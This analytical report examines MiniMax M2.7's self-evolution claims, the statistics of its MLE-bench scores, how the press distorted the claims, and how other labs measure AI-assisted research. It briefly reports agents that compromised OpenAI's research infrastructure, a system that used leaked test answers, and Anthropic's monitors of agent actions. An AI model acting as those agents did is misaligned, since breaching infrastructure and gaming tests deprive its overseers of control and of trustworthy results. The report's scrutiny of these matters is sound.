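| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.7% | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.7% | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2% | 47 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 66.6% | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.6% | 44 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5% | 34 |

The announcement described M2.7 as "second only to" Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but it omitted Sonnet 4.6, which scored higher than GPT-5.4 in the technical report. M2.7 therefore tied for fourth place.

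### How small the gaps are

M2.7 won three fewer medals than GPT-5.4 and six fewer than Opus 4.6, or one and two fewer per run. If the 66 attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 5.8 percentage points for M2.7's medal rate and about 7.8 points for the difference between M2.7 and Opus 4.6, not much less than the 9.1-point gap between them.

But the attempts aren't independent, since each model tried the same 22 competitions three times. A model might win a medal for cats and dogs in every run and never win one in another competition. Its total would then vary less between runs than the calculation assumes. If M2.7's best run was the one with the most medals, its three runs must have won 15, 15 and 14 medals, for a total of 44. The standard error of the average would then be only about 1.5 points, and Opus 4.6 might well finish ahead again if MiniMax repeated the test on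 the same competitions.

Making three attempts at one competition gives little more information than making one about how the models would do in other competitions, so the useful sample for predicting that is closer to 22 than to 66. The standard error of M2.7's rate is then about 10 points. Comparing models on the same competitions removes some of this uncertainty, but the test is still too small to rank close models by their general skill at machine learning.

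OpenAI advises anyone using the benchmark to do at least three runs and report the standard error. MiniMax did three runs but didn't report the standard error. It also hasn't published the per-competition results that would allow a proper comparison.

Some of the competitions also have faults. One involves predicting whether an online request for a free pizza will succeed. OpenAI warns in the *MLE-bench* repository that this competition's data includes a field that gives away the outcome, and says the competition should be dropped. In three others, the top and median scores are nearly the same, so a tiny difference can decide who wins a medal. These faults affect 4 of the 22 competitions, and M2.7 trails GPT-5.4 by one medal per run.

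MiniMax's agent could search the web, where people have published solutions to many Kaggle competitions. The benchmark's rules forbid agents from viewing these solutions. Chan and colleagues supply a program that compares an agent's code with 50 popular public solutions and flags close copies, but MiniMax doesn't say whether it used this program or blocked the relevant websites. Even without web access, a model may have read the solutions during training. Chan and colleagues found no sign that this had raised GPT-4o's scores, though they couldn't rule it out for later models. If the other companies' models had the same tools, web search would affect the medal rates more than the ranking.

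### The missing run without the loop

MiniMax presents the result as evidence of self-evolution, and its technical report says M2.7's medal rate rose steadily as the runs went on. To show that the memory and self-criticism caused this, MiniMax would need to run M2.7 without them. In that run, M2.7 could have the same 24 hours and chip, make a series of fresh attempts at each competition, and submit the one with the best validation score. MiniMax hasn't reported such a run for M2.7 or any other model.

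Medal rates can rise with more attempts even if an agent learns nothing from them. When Chan and colleagues ran o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, on all 75 competitions, it won medals in 16.9% of them with one attempt at each. The rate roughly doubled to 34.1% when it had eight separate attempts at each competition and needed a medal in only one of them. More time also helps. GPT-4o's rate rose from 8.7% after 24 hours to 11.8% after 100 hours.

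Some evidence suggests that accumulated notes can make a large difference. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes HASTE, a system that stores skills from its earlier work on machine learning tasks. HASTE won medals in 9 of the Lite competitions (40.9%) in a single pass without stored skills, and in 17 (77.3%) after it had built up skills. However, it gathered those skills over several phases, so some of the improvement could have come from extra attempts.

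*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen et al., 2026) controlled for this by giving every version of its agent 100 rounds and changing one part of the agent's memory at a time. The basic agent kept its most recent attempts and dropped the oldest when it ran out of space. Another version kept a short digest of every attempt and could reopen the full record of any attempt. Both were tested on ten MLE-bench competitions, on a scale where a do-nothing entry scores 0 and the gold-medal threshold is 100. The digests raised the score of the open model gpt-oss-120b from 70.5 to 76.1, but raised that of the much stronger GPT-6 Sol only from 93.2 to 94.7.

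A third version, which merged older attempts into one running summary, lowered GPT-6 Sol's score to 91.6. So memory design can raise or lower a score, and it seems to matter less for a strong model. M2.7's agent also wrote a note after every round, but MiniMax doesn't say what happened to old notes once they no longer fit in the model's input. Tam and colleagues tested different kinds of memory within a loop, so their study doesn't show what an agent would score without one.

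Comparing M2.7 with M2.5 is more informative because the two models have almost the same design. If MiniMax ran both in the same harness, as its report indicates, the rise from 34 medals to 44 came mostly from M2.7's new weights. This is good evidence that M2.7 is better than M2.5 at this kind of engineering. It doesn't show what improved the weights, since MiniMax also added new kinds of training tasks over the course of the series, including machine learning engineering.

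### Scores since M2.7

By late 2026, a medal rate of 66.6% was no longer close to the best. On the leaderboard in OpenAI's repository, whose latest entries date from February 2026, two systems built mainly on Gemini 3 Pro scored 80.3% on the Lite competitions. A third scored 90.9%, but its developers said it had used leaked test answers in some of the benchmark's tasks.

In October 2026, Du and colleagues published results for several newer models. They ran each one in their own research harness and in a general coding harness, either OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code:

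| Model | Research harness | Coding harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% (Codex) |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% (Claude Code) |
| Kimi-K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% (Claude Code) |
| MLExpert | 72.7% | 69.7% (Claude Code) |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.2% | 54.5% (Codex) |

These figures aren't directly comparable with M2.7's, because Du and colleagues allowed 12 hours for each competition instead of 24 and used an H200, a much more powerful chip than the A30. But the table shows how much a score depends on the harness. MiniMax M3, a successor to M2.7, lost 13.7 points when it moved from one harness to the other, more than the gap between M2.7 and Opus 4.6 in MiniMax's own test. The effect also differs between models, since GLM-5.3 did better in the coding harness and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse.

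Scores on the Lite competitions have risen less than the models have improved. In November 2026, Tam and colleagues combined their two best memory methods in a system called MLEvolver and ran it with GPT-6 Sol. It won medals in 16 of the 22 competitions (72.7%), the same rate MiniMax reported for Sonnet 4.6 in the spring. The Lite competitions no longer distinguish well between strong models, and researchers have built harder tests of AI research.

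MLExpert now reaches this level even though it is far smaller than M2.7, with 35 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. Du and colleagues made it by training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on machine learning tasks, which raised its medal rate in their harness from 37.9% to 72.7%. That training changed the model's weights, whereas M2.7 didn't change its own weights in either of MiniMax's tests.

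## How did analysts and the media read the claim in March 2026?

People who wrote about M2.7's self-evolution claim in March 2026 had little to rely on besides MiniMax's own announcement of 18 March. The technical report came two months later. Some readers concluded from much the same text that engineers had a better tool, and others that a runaway loop of self-improvement had begun.

### A listed company with a closed model

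MiniMax was newly listed, so investors as well as developers were reading its statements about automating its own work. On 8 March, Xiong, Zhang and Chen (2026) opened their Guosen Securities note, *领先的大模型开发公司，产品商业化迅速推进*, with MiniMax's claim that M2.5 completed 30% of the company's tasks, and added that the share was still rising. MiniMax's stock jumped nearly 24% the next day. CnTechPost attributed the jump largely to heavy use of MiniMax's models in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Investors were therefore already enthusiastic about the company before M2.7 came out.

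OpenAI had also said a month earlier that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex helped develop the model, which made MiniMax's claim sound less strange.

Some writers thought the bigger news was that MiniMax had kept the weights closed. VentureBeat took this as a sign that Chinese startups were turning to proprietary models, and CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades*, from early April, made it the main story. The change was easy to miss, and even Latent Space's *MiniMax 2.7* (2026), an issue of a newsletter for AI engineers, called M2.7 an open model in its headline.

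### From "reportedly" to "hard takeoff"

VentureBeat called the release a "move toward recursive self-improvement" and suggested that companies adopting models able to improve their own harnesses might improve faster than those that rely on people alone. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it was MiniMax's 30% gain on internal evaluation sets, with no held-out test. VentureBeat also told operations teams that M2.7 could cut recovery from live system failures to under three minutes. MiniMax had said only that this happened "on multiple occasions" and gave no typical time.

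The Decoder was more careful. It put "reportedly" in its headline, attributed most of the results to MiniMax and warned that benchmark scores depend heavily on how the tests are run. It also discussed the claim alongside OpenAI's and older research on self-improving programs, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 "Gödel machine", which would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. Even so, it stated as fact in its second sentence that M2.7 "improved its own training process".

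Latent Space wrote that the announcement recalled autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's project in which an agent runs training experiments by itself, "although they only claim" that M2.7 can handle 30–50% of the workflow. The caveat is justified, because MiniMax's headline suggested an AI researcher working alone, but by the company's own figure people still do at least half of the work.

Chinese financial analysts went further than the technology press. On 30 March, Ren and Xie (2026), in *MiniMax 发布 M2.7 自进化大模型*, told clients of the brokerage Huaxin Securities that M2.7 broke with the human-led way of developing models. They said it had a "complete closed-loop" system for improving itself, which greatly reduced human work and lowered research costs. They didn't quantify either saving or mention the 30–50% figure. They listed risks from AI spending, competition, user growth and exchange rates,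 but not the possibility that MiniMax had overstated what the model did. They recommended that investors watch companies that work with MiniMax or built M2.7 into their products early.

The announcement describes researchers directing the work, which is hard to reconcile with a "closed loop." MiniMax claimed a closed loop only for the 100 rounds of harness editing, and even for those rounds, staff had set the task.

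By early April, self-evolution had become part of the case for buying MiniMax shares. CIW listed cheaper and faster model development through self-evolution as one of three arguments in the company's favour. MiniMax was then worth about $38 billion, more than 480 times its revenue over the previous year, and all six analysts who covered the shares rated them a buy. CIW also gave other reasons for the high valuation, including MiniMax's low prices and its sales outside China, so we can't tell how much of the valuation was due to self-evolution.

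Newsletters written for enthusiasts were the least restrained. In Natural 20's *it evolved 100+ times with zero human input*, Wes Roth wrote that MiniMax had built a research agent and "let it run their internal AI lab". He said the agent handled "everything a team of engineers used to do", but then contradicted this by putting its share of the work at 30 to 50 percent. His phrase "Zero humans" is a fair summary of the 100-round test, though, which MiniMax said M2.7 ran "entirely autonomously". Coding Beauty's *Is this it?* asked whether this was how AI would reach the singularity, a point at which it improves itself faster than people can follow.

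On 27 March, Mindplex's *New model demonstrates practical steps toward AI self-evolution* (2026) ended a fairly sober account of M2.7 by quoting the YouTuber Matthew Berman: "Hard Takeoff has started". A hard takeoff is a very fast rise in AI ability, driven by AI improving itself. Ending with the quotation made M2.7 look like the proof, but the phrase, the most dramatic of the month, may not have been about M2.7. It is the title of a Berman video, which digifella's *AI Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) summarizes as an argument about AI development in general. In the video, Berman says that agents now contribute to their own improvement, that researchers increasingly guide instead of build, and that computing power is becoming the main limit.

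Developers were less enthusiastic, mostly for reasons unrelated to self-evolution. In a Reddit discussion summarised by Latent Space, commenters said that many models do well on benchmarks but struggle with unfamiliar work, and that they would wait for users' tests. Huge Magazine (2026) introduced M2.7 on 19 March as a model that "Reportedly Wrote Some of Its Own Homework". An angel investor who blogs as Tremendous (2026) asked M2.7 three questions, about war damage to energy sites, El Niño and helium startups, and gave it a C-minus overall after it got the El Niño question wrong. Three questions are weak evidence about any model, and none concerned AI research.

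### How the claim changed in retelling

The claim attached to the 30–50% figure changed on the first day. MiniMax described "the daily routine of our RL team" and wrote that M2.7 "is capable of handling 30%-50% of the workflow". VentureBeat wrote that M2.7 "handled between 30 percent and 50 percent of its own development workflow". A few days later, DeepLearning.AI, crediting VentureBeat, wrote in its news digest *MiniMax's M2.7 model competes with Gemini and Opus* (2026) that the model "autonomously handled 30 to 50 percent of its own reinforcement learning development workflow".

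VentureBeat changed MiniMax's claim in three ways. It reported that the model had done what MiniMax said it could do. It also applied a figure about one team's routine to the whole development of a model, which includes collecting text, the long first stage of training, and testing. If, hypothetically, reinforcement learning experiments were a third of the work of making M2.7, 30–50% of that third would be only 10–17% of the total. Finally, "its own" implied that the work had produced M2.7, though MiniMax had described a team that runs experiments for its models in general. DeepLearning.AI applied the figure only to reinforcement learning, but it added "autonomously", which left out the researchers' role.

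Coverage distorted the harness-editing test even more, because several writers presented it as training. On launch day, the Chinese site LMLearning published *MiniMax M2.7 发布* (2026) under a headline saying that the model had begun to help train itself. Two days later, van Weelie (2026) used a similar headline in *MiniMax releases M2.7* for the consultancy DataNorth. Both writers correctly described the test in the body text as changes to a scaffold, but CIW and Coding Beauty described the test itself as training.

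| Source | What M2.7 worked on |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | "scaffold code" |
| LMLearning, headline | Training itself |
| van Weelie, headline | "part of its own training" |
| van Weelie, text | "its own scaffolding code" |
| CIW | "its training infrastructure" |
| Coding Beauty | "its own architecture" |

CIW's version also gets details wrong because of this mistake. M2.7 added loop detection to the harness, but CIW called it "loop prevention in the training workflow", which would be a different fix to a different program. CIW also wrote that M2.7 found improvements that human engineers "had not prioritized", but MiniMax doesn't say what its engineers had or hadn't tried. Coding Beauty's wording is even less accurate, since M2.7 has the same basic network design as M2.5.

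MiniMax is partly to blame for the misreading. Near the top of the announcement, it wrote that "we further let the model improve its learning process and harness", but it never explained "learning process", which a reader could easily take to mean training. The announcement also describes the reinforcement learning work just before the 100 rounds and treats both as self-evolution, although only the first involves training. Someone reading quickly could assume that the reinforcement learning work was as autonomous as the 100 rounds, and conclude that the model trains itself without human help.

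### The readings that the announcement supported

i-SCOOP's *MiniMax M2.7 improves itself*, which appeared while the model was still proprietary, gave the most careful reading. Despite its bold headline, the article explained that the news was "not autonomous retraining" but "system level self revision", meaning the model helped refine its harness. People still set the goals and decided what counted as success. i-SCOOP also pointed out that the most striking claims came from MiniMax itself.

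The newsletter Daily Dose of Data Science made the same distinction in *MiniMax M2.7: The self-refactoring Agent architecture*. It correctly concluded that a company could keep the loop running in a live product without retraining anything, because the weights "never change" during the loop. But it also expected the ceiling on performance to keep rising as the model edits its harness. Experiments by Ursekar and colleagues suggest otherwise, since models gained far less when they started from a good harness.

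These corrections can also go too far. After MiniMax published the weights in April, a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, called the work impressive but said that the model was "not doing any modifications to its own weights", for example by changing the training code. This is true of the 100 rounds. In the reinforcement learning team's work, however, the agent does change code used in training, which has some effect on new weights. Headlines about a model that helps with training are therefore defensible if they refer to the team's daily work, with researchers in charge, but wrong if they refer to the test in which M2.7 worked alone.

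CIW made errors about the 100 rounds, but it correctly cautioned that the 30–50% figure didn't mean M2.7 had done half of MiniMax's fundamental research. It said the figure covered operational tasks such as watching experiments and repeating evaluations. That fits most of the activities MiniMax lists, though MiniMax also includes literature review and code fixes.

### The first outside scores

Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, scored M2.7 at 50 on the version of its Intelligence Index then in use. The index combines tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and agent work. M2.5 had scored 42 a month earlier. This tied M2.7 with GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and placed it eighth in the world, according to VentureBeat.

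In *MiniMax M2.7: Everything you need to know* (2026), Artificial Analysis attributed the gain mainly to better results on practical agent tasks and fewer false answers. On GDPval-AA, a test of office and professional work, M2.7's Elo rating rose from 1203 to 1494. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and under the standard formula a lead of 291 points means that M2.7's work should win about 84% of the time against M2.5's:

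1 / (1 + 10^(−291/400)) ≈ 0.84.

The other large gain was on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. M2.7 scored +1, against −40 for M2.5. It doesn't seem to have known any more. When M2.5 couldn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 89% of the time instead of declining to answer. For M2.7 the rate was 34%. If *a* is the share of right answers and *h* is this hallucination rate, then

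score = 100 × (*a* − *h*(1 − *a*)).

Solving for *a* gives about 26% for both models. The share of questions answered wrongly fell from roughly 66% for M2.5 to 25% for M2.7, while the share declined rose from 8% to 49%. This is a real improvement for users, and MiniMax could have produced it by rewarding the model for declining questions it would otherwise get wrong.

M2.7 also used about 87 million tokens to complete the index, 55% more than M2.5, so some of its gain may come from longer reasoning. Its score fell 11 points on one part of the index, τ²-Bench, which tests agents in customer service.

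M2.7 did less well on BridgeBench, a benchmark that the startup BridgeMind designed for "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and the model writes it. VentureBeat reported on launch day that M2.7 ranked 19th, while M2.5 ranked 12th. These ranks don't show how far apart the scores were. If the models in the middle of the table have nearly equal scores, a drop of a point or two could lower a model by seven places.

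Neither result tests the self-evolution claim, because both measure the finished model and the claim is about who did the work of making it. To find out how much the agent added to the index score of 50, we would need to know what MiniMax's staff would have scored by 18 March with the same computing power but no agent. We can't work this out from the 8-point rise over M2.5. The agent added one point if the staff would have reached 49 without it, and six if they would have reached 44. It could even have lowered the score, if the staff spent more time correcting it than it saved them.

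The same goes for the fall on BridgeBench. CIW took it as a sign that self-evolution "does not guarantee improvement on every axis", but M2.7 might have ranked even lower without the agent's help, or MiniMax might have chosen to concentrate on other skills. Artificial Analysis and BridgeMind also didn't run M2.7 in the improved internal harness from the 100-round test, so their scores would hardly reflect what M2.7 achieved there.

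CIW suggested that investors watch how quickly MiniMax releases new models. It listed M2 in October, M2.5 in February and M2.7 in March, and noted that the gap between releases was shrinking. Those dates give gaps of 109 and 33 days, but CIW left out M2.1, which MiniMax released on 22 December. With M2.1 included, the gaps are 56, 53 and 33 days, so only the last is clearly shorter. MiniMax could have shortened it just by releasing a smaller improvement sooner.

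## How do other AI companies' accounts of AI-assisted development compare?

MiniMax wasn't the first company to report that a model had helped develop itself, and by late 2026 several companies were publishing figures on AI's role in their development work. Their accounts help show how unusual M2.7's role was in March. But each company counts something different, so the company with the highest percentage doesn't necessarily have the most automated research.

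### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, six weeks before the M2.7 announcement, OpenAI released a programming model that it called "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) gives details similar to those MiniMax later described. Researchers used early versions of the model to monitor and debug the training run for the release, and to follow patterns throughout training. Engineers used the model to adapt the harness and find bugs in how it assembled the model's input text. During the launch, the model adjusted the number of chips serving users as traffic rose and fell.

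OpenAI describes one example of test evaluation in some detail. A researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model did in each turn of a conversation. GPT-5.3-Codex devised several simple text-matching rules to estimate how often users sounded pleased or displeased, how often the agent had to ask a clarifying question, and how far each task had advanced. It then ran the rules over all the session logs and wrote a report.

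OpenAI wrote of a "powerful acceleration" of its teams but gave no percentage and did not compare how long work took with and without the model. MiniMax went further by putting a number on the model's share of the work. It also said that M2.7 had written a whole research harness and edited another for 100 rounds on its own, whereas in OpenAI's account staff used the model on the harness. But OpenAI had already described using its model to monitor runs, read logs and fix code, as MiniMax did with M2.7.

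### What OpenAI's RSI Index covers

When OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in July, it published scores on its RSI Index, which combines results from internal tests built from real AI research tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the tasks include debugging research systems, running machine learning experiments, improving another model, and optimising training recipes and kernels (the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip). Sol, the flagship GPT-5.6 model, scored 57.9%, up from 41.7% for the previous model, GPT-5.5.

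OpenAI also published scores on four separate tests under the heading of self-improvement:

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging Evaluation | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| KernelGen 1P | 61.1% | 49.2% | 22.4% | 29.3% |
| NanoGPT | 9.69% | 14.5% | 1.66% | 2.65% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 50.3% | 51.5% | 29.6% | 38.8% |
| **RSI Index** | **57.9%** | **56.3%** | **41.9%** | **41.7%** |

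The four tests average 47.3% for Sol and 30.2% for GPT-5.5, which doesn't match their index scores. Luna trails GPT-5.5 on three of the tests and leads by less than a point on the fourth, yet its index is slightly higher. No weighted average of the four tests produces all four models' index scores, so the index must include other tests, or OpenAI must convert the scores before combining them. OpenAI doesn't explain which in the announcement. The announcement also omits the tasks and the score an experienced researcher would get, so a reader can't tell whether 57.9% is close to a professional standard or far below it.

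OpenAI gave both models the same tests, so the rise of 16.2 points is still good evidence that Sol is better than GPT-5.5 at the kinds of research task OpenAI chose. OpenAI also says in its caption that the model is "accelerating internal research across the board", but a test score can't show that. A model that debugs well may help a researcher little if most of the delay comes from waiting for chips.

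OpenAI also gave a demonstration that goes beyond anything MiniMax claims for M2.7. The Decoder reported that Sol, given a loosely worded prompt, had by itself post-trained the smaller Luna model, which means it did the training that follows the first long stage of learning from text. The instructions covered the training settings, chip selection, launch scripts and checks on the run. Kathy Shi, a researcher at OpenAI, said that a team of senior researchers might once have done this work. But Luna scores lower than Sol on every test in the table, and training a weaker model is a different achievement from finding out how to make a stronger one.

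OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the three models, states that none of them reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, examined Sol before the general release and didn't believe it would enable fully automated AI research and development.

### The "automated research intern"

In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced that it would have an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September it said it had met that goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take an experienced researcher several days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

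Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition of an intern, taken the measurements and published the grade. The definition is also fairly easy to satisfy, because an agent still counts as an intern if a person chooses the task, specifies it well and corrects the agent along the way.

Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents, at the prices customers pay. The research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of an agent running, for every workday of human labour. If a researcher works for eight hours and keeps four agents busy for six hours each, the agents run for 24 hours, or three agent-workdays. That doesn't mean they produced as much as three more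 researchers would have. One agent might have spent its six hours on a repair that a person could have made in twenty minutes, and two others might have tried the same idea. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they replace.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty, but agents often still needed human help on longer tasks. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents wrote. MiniMax's reinforcement learning team divides work between people and agents in much the same way.

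The most convincing evidence may be a drop in researchers' requests for help at OpenAI, which the company didn't set out to measure. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Researchers had no reason to stop asking colleagues for help unless they were getting it elsewhere. MiniMax claims the same kind of saving when it says one agent can do work that used to require people from several teams, but it offers no comparable record.

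None of these figures shows a measured increase in research progress, as OpenAI largely acknowledges. It expects overall progress to be slower than the growth in these figures because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck. Its computing power also grew, which could explain part of the rise in experiments per researcher. A company can also use more agents while training less. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with heavy restrictions, and the computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adjusted. Yet the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record high in August.

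### Code at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported the highest share of AI-written code. *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code Anthropic merged at more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In an October securities filing, the company reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September.

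AI's share of the code depends on what counts as code. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's leaders had estimated more than 90% earlier in the year, but that estimate included scripts, which programmers often write for a single use. The lower figure of just over 80% counts merged code, which becomes part of the company's permanent software.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at Google. That figure covers far more than model development, including code for products like Google Maps, and it leaves out uses of AI that produce no code, such as planning a training run. So we can't tell from Google's 50% and Anthropic's 90% which company has automated more of its AI research.

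Anthropic's figures show that code output is a poor measure of research speed. Its engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company conceded that this overstates the gain in productivity. In a survey, the median staff estimate of that gain was fourfold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that by August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

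The first and last of these numbers can both be right. If coding takes up a share *f* of research time and AI makes it *k* times as fast instead of instant, Amdahl's law gives

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f* / *k*).

If coding is half of the work and becomes eight times as fast, research becomes 1.78 times as fast. The overall speedup stays below 2x if coding is less than 57% of the work. The real gain is probably smaller, because eight times as much code isn't eight times as much useful code, and people have to review at least some of it.

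The survey estimate is the weakest of the three. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. MiniMax hasn't explained how it arrived at 30–50%, but if it asked its researchers, the same problems would apply.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

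In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the method behind the estimate and reports measurements of how the company oversees its agents and divides up its computing power.

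IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes the steps:

1. Anthropic sampled its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks in model development.
2. It grouped the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, of which 378 are at the finest level. A broad category might be running experiments, and a fine one diagnosing a crashed run.
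3. Claude investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as a judge, rated the degree of automation.

The ratings use a scale from the research group Epoch AI that resembles the levels for self-driving cars. It runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, through assistance and collaboration to AL4 and AL5. "Led" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. At AL5 the AI works with no human involvement, and Anthropic found no research task at that level. More than 90% of the work was rated as collaboration or higher, so Claude collaborated without leading on roughly two-thirds of it.

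A task can be AI-led even if a person decided it was worth doing, as long as the agent then did most of it. For example, an agent that is told to "find out why this run crashed" and returns a tested fix has led that task, even though it had no say in what the run was for. So saying that Claude "led" 26% of research doesn't mean that it chose a quarter of the projects.

The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months also exaggerates how much the work changed, because the figure counts tasks that cross a threshold. A measure of hours would have risen more slowly. Suppose a judge rates a task as AI-led when the agent does at least 80% of it. If the agent's share of a task rose from 75% in February to 85% in August, the task would go from not counting at all to counting in full. When many tasks are just below the threshold, a moderate improvement in the model can move a lot of them across it in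 a few months.

Using Claude as the judge allows far more work to be rated than people could manage, but it adds some risk of error. The investigator and the judge are both versions of Claude, so they may share a tendency to over- or underrate what Claude does. They also depend on written records, so the judge could give the agent too much credit. An agent usually leaves a full log, while a researcher who works out the answer on a walk may leave one line in a message. A sample of tasks rated by the people who did them would help check for these errors.

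Even so, this is a much better measurement than MiniMax's. Anthropic specifies the unit (a task), the period, the source of the tasks and the standard for each level, so someone who disagrees with the 26% can point to the step they think is wrong, which isn't possible with MiniMax's 30–50%.

Anthropic's figures on oversight show that people supervise most of its agents' activity only through other software. In August its agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. Other software reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which only about 50 go to a person. This monitoring is for dangerous behaviour, and researchers presumably also look at the results of their own tasks.

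### An outside check on Anthropic

The share of work done by AI can't show whether models are improving faster. METR investigated this for Anthropic over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

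These numbers fit with Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would have been 1.2. On that simple reading, research progressed about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI.

METR's estimate, however, ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If AI also caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, its effect would be about 1.3 times. AI models also tend to do best on well-defined tasks, so progress on messier work could be slower.

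Outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old rate. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but readers have to trust it on much of the supporting evidence.

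Anthropic and OpenAI have since published another measure of progress, the loss of their models after the first long stage of training. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A curve of loss over time could show whether progress is speeding up without anyone having to decide which tasks AI led. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A company whose agents mostly improve reinforcement learning, as MiniMax's do, could speed up its progress a great deal without affecting the curve.

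### The accounts side by side

| Account | What it counts | Denominator | Who measures | Human role | Method published? | Faster model progress shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7, 30–50% | Work the agent handles, in no stated unit | One team's daily workflow | MiniMax | Plan, review, make major decisions | No | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Examples of help, with no total | None | OpenAI | Use the model on their own tasks | No | No |
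| OpenAI RSI Index, 57.9% | Success on tests | OpenAI's internal test tasks | OpenAI | Design the tests | Kinds of task and four scores | No |
| OpenAI, 3.1 agent-workdays | Hours agents run | Hours people work | OpenAI | Set priorities, judge results | In outline | No |
| Anthropic, over 90% | Code Claude wrote | All code contributions | Anthropic | Not part of the figure | Headline figure | No |
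| Anthropic, 26% | Work rated as AI-led | AI research and development | Anthropic, with Claude as judge | Supervise | Yes, in outline | No |
| Google, 50% | Code AI generated | New code across Google | Google | Not part of the figure | Headline figure | No |
| METR on Anthropic, about 2× | Speed of model improvement | Anthropic's earlier speed | METR, with Anthropic's data | Not part of the figure | In part, with redactions | Yes, with wide uncertainty |

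Ranking the percentages would put Anthropic's code first and its research last, but the ranking would be meaningless because the percentages measure different things. Suppose a laboratory has a project of ten tasks that would take people 100 hours, 40 of them spent writing code. If its agents write 90% of the code and do nothing else, they do 36 hours of that work, or 36% of the workflow. If only two of the ten tasks are almost entirely coding, a judge might rate 20% of the project as AI-led. The same model might also score 58% on research tests unrelated to the project. The laboratory could then truthfully report 90%, 36%, 20% or 58% for the same model.

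Suppose a second laboratory has the same project, and its agents write only half of the code but also do 25 of the other 60 hours of work by reading logs and analysing results, for a total of 45 hours. Its agents do a smaller share of the coding than the first laboratory's (50% compared with 90%) but a larger share of the whole workflow (45% compared with 36%). Neither percentage is enough to predict which laboratory will have the better model next year, since that also depends on computing power and on whether the experiments were worth running.

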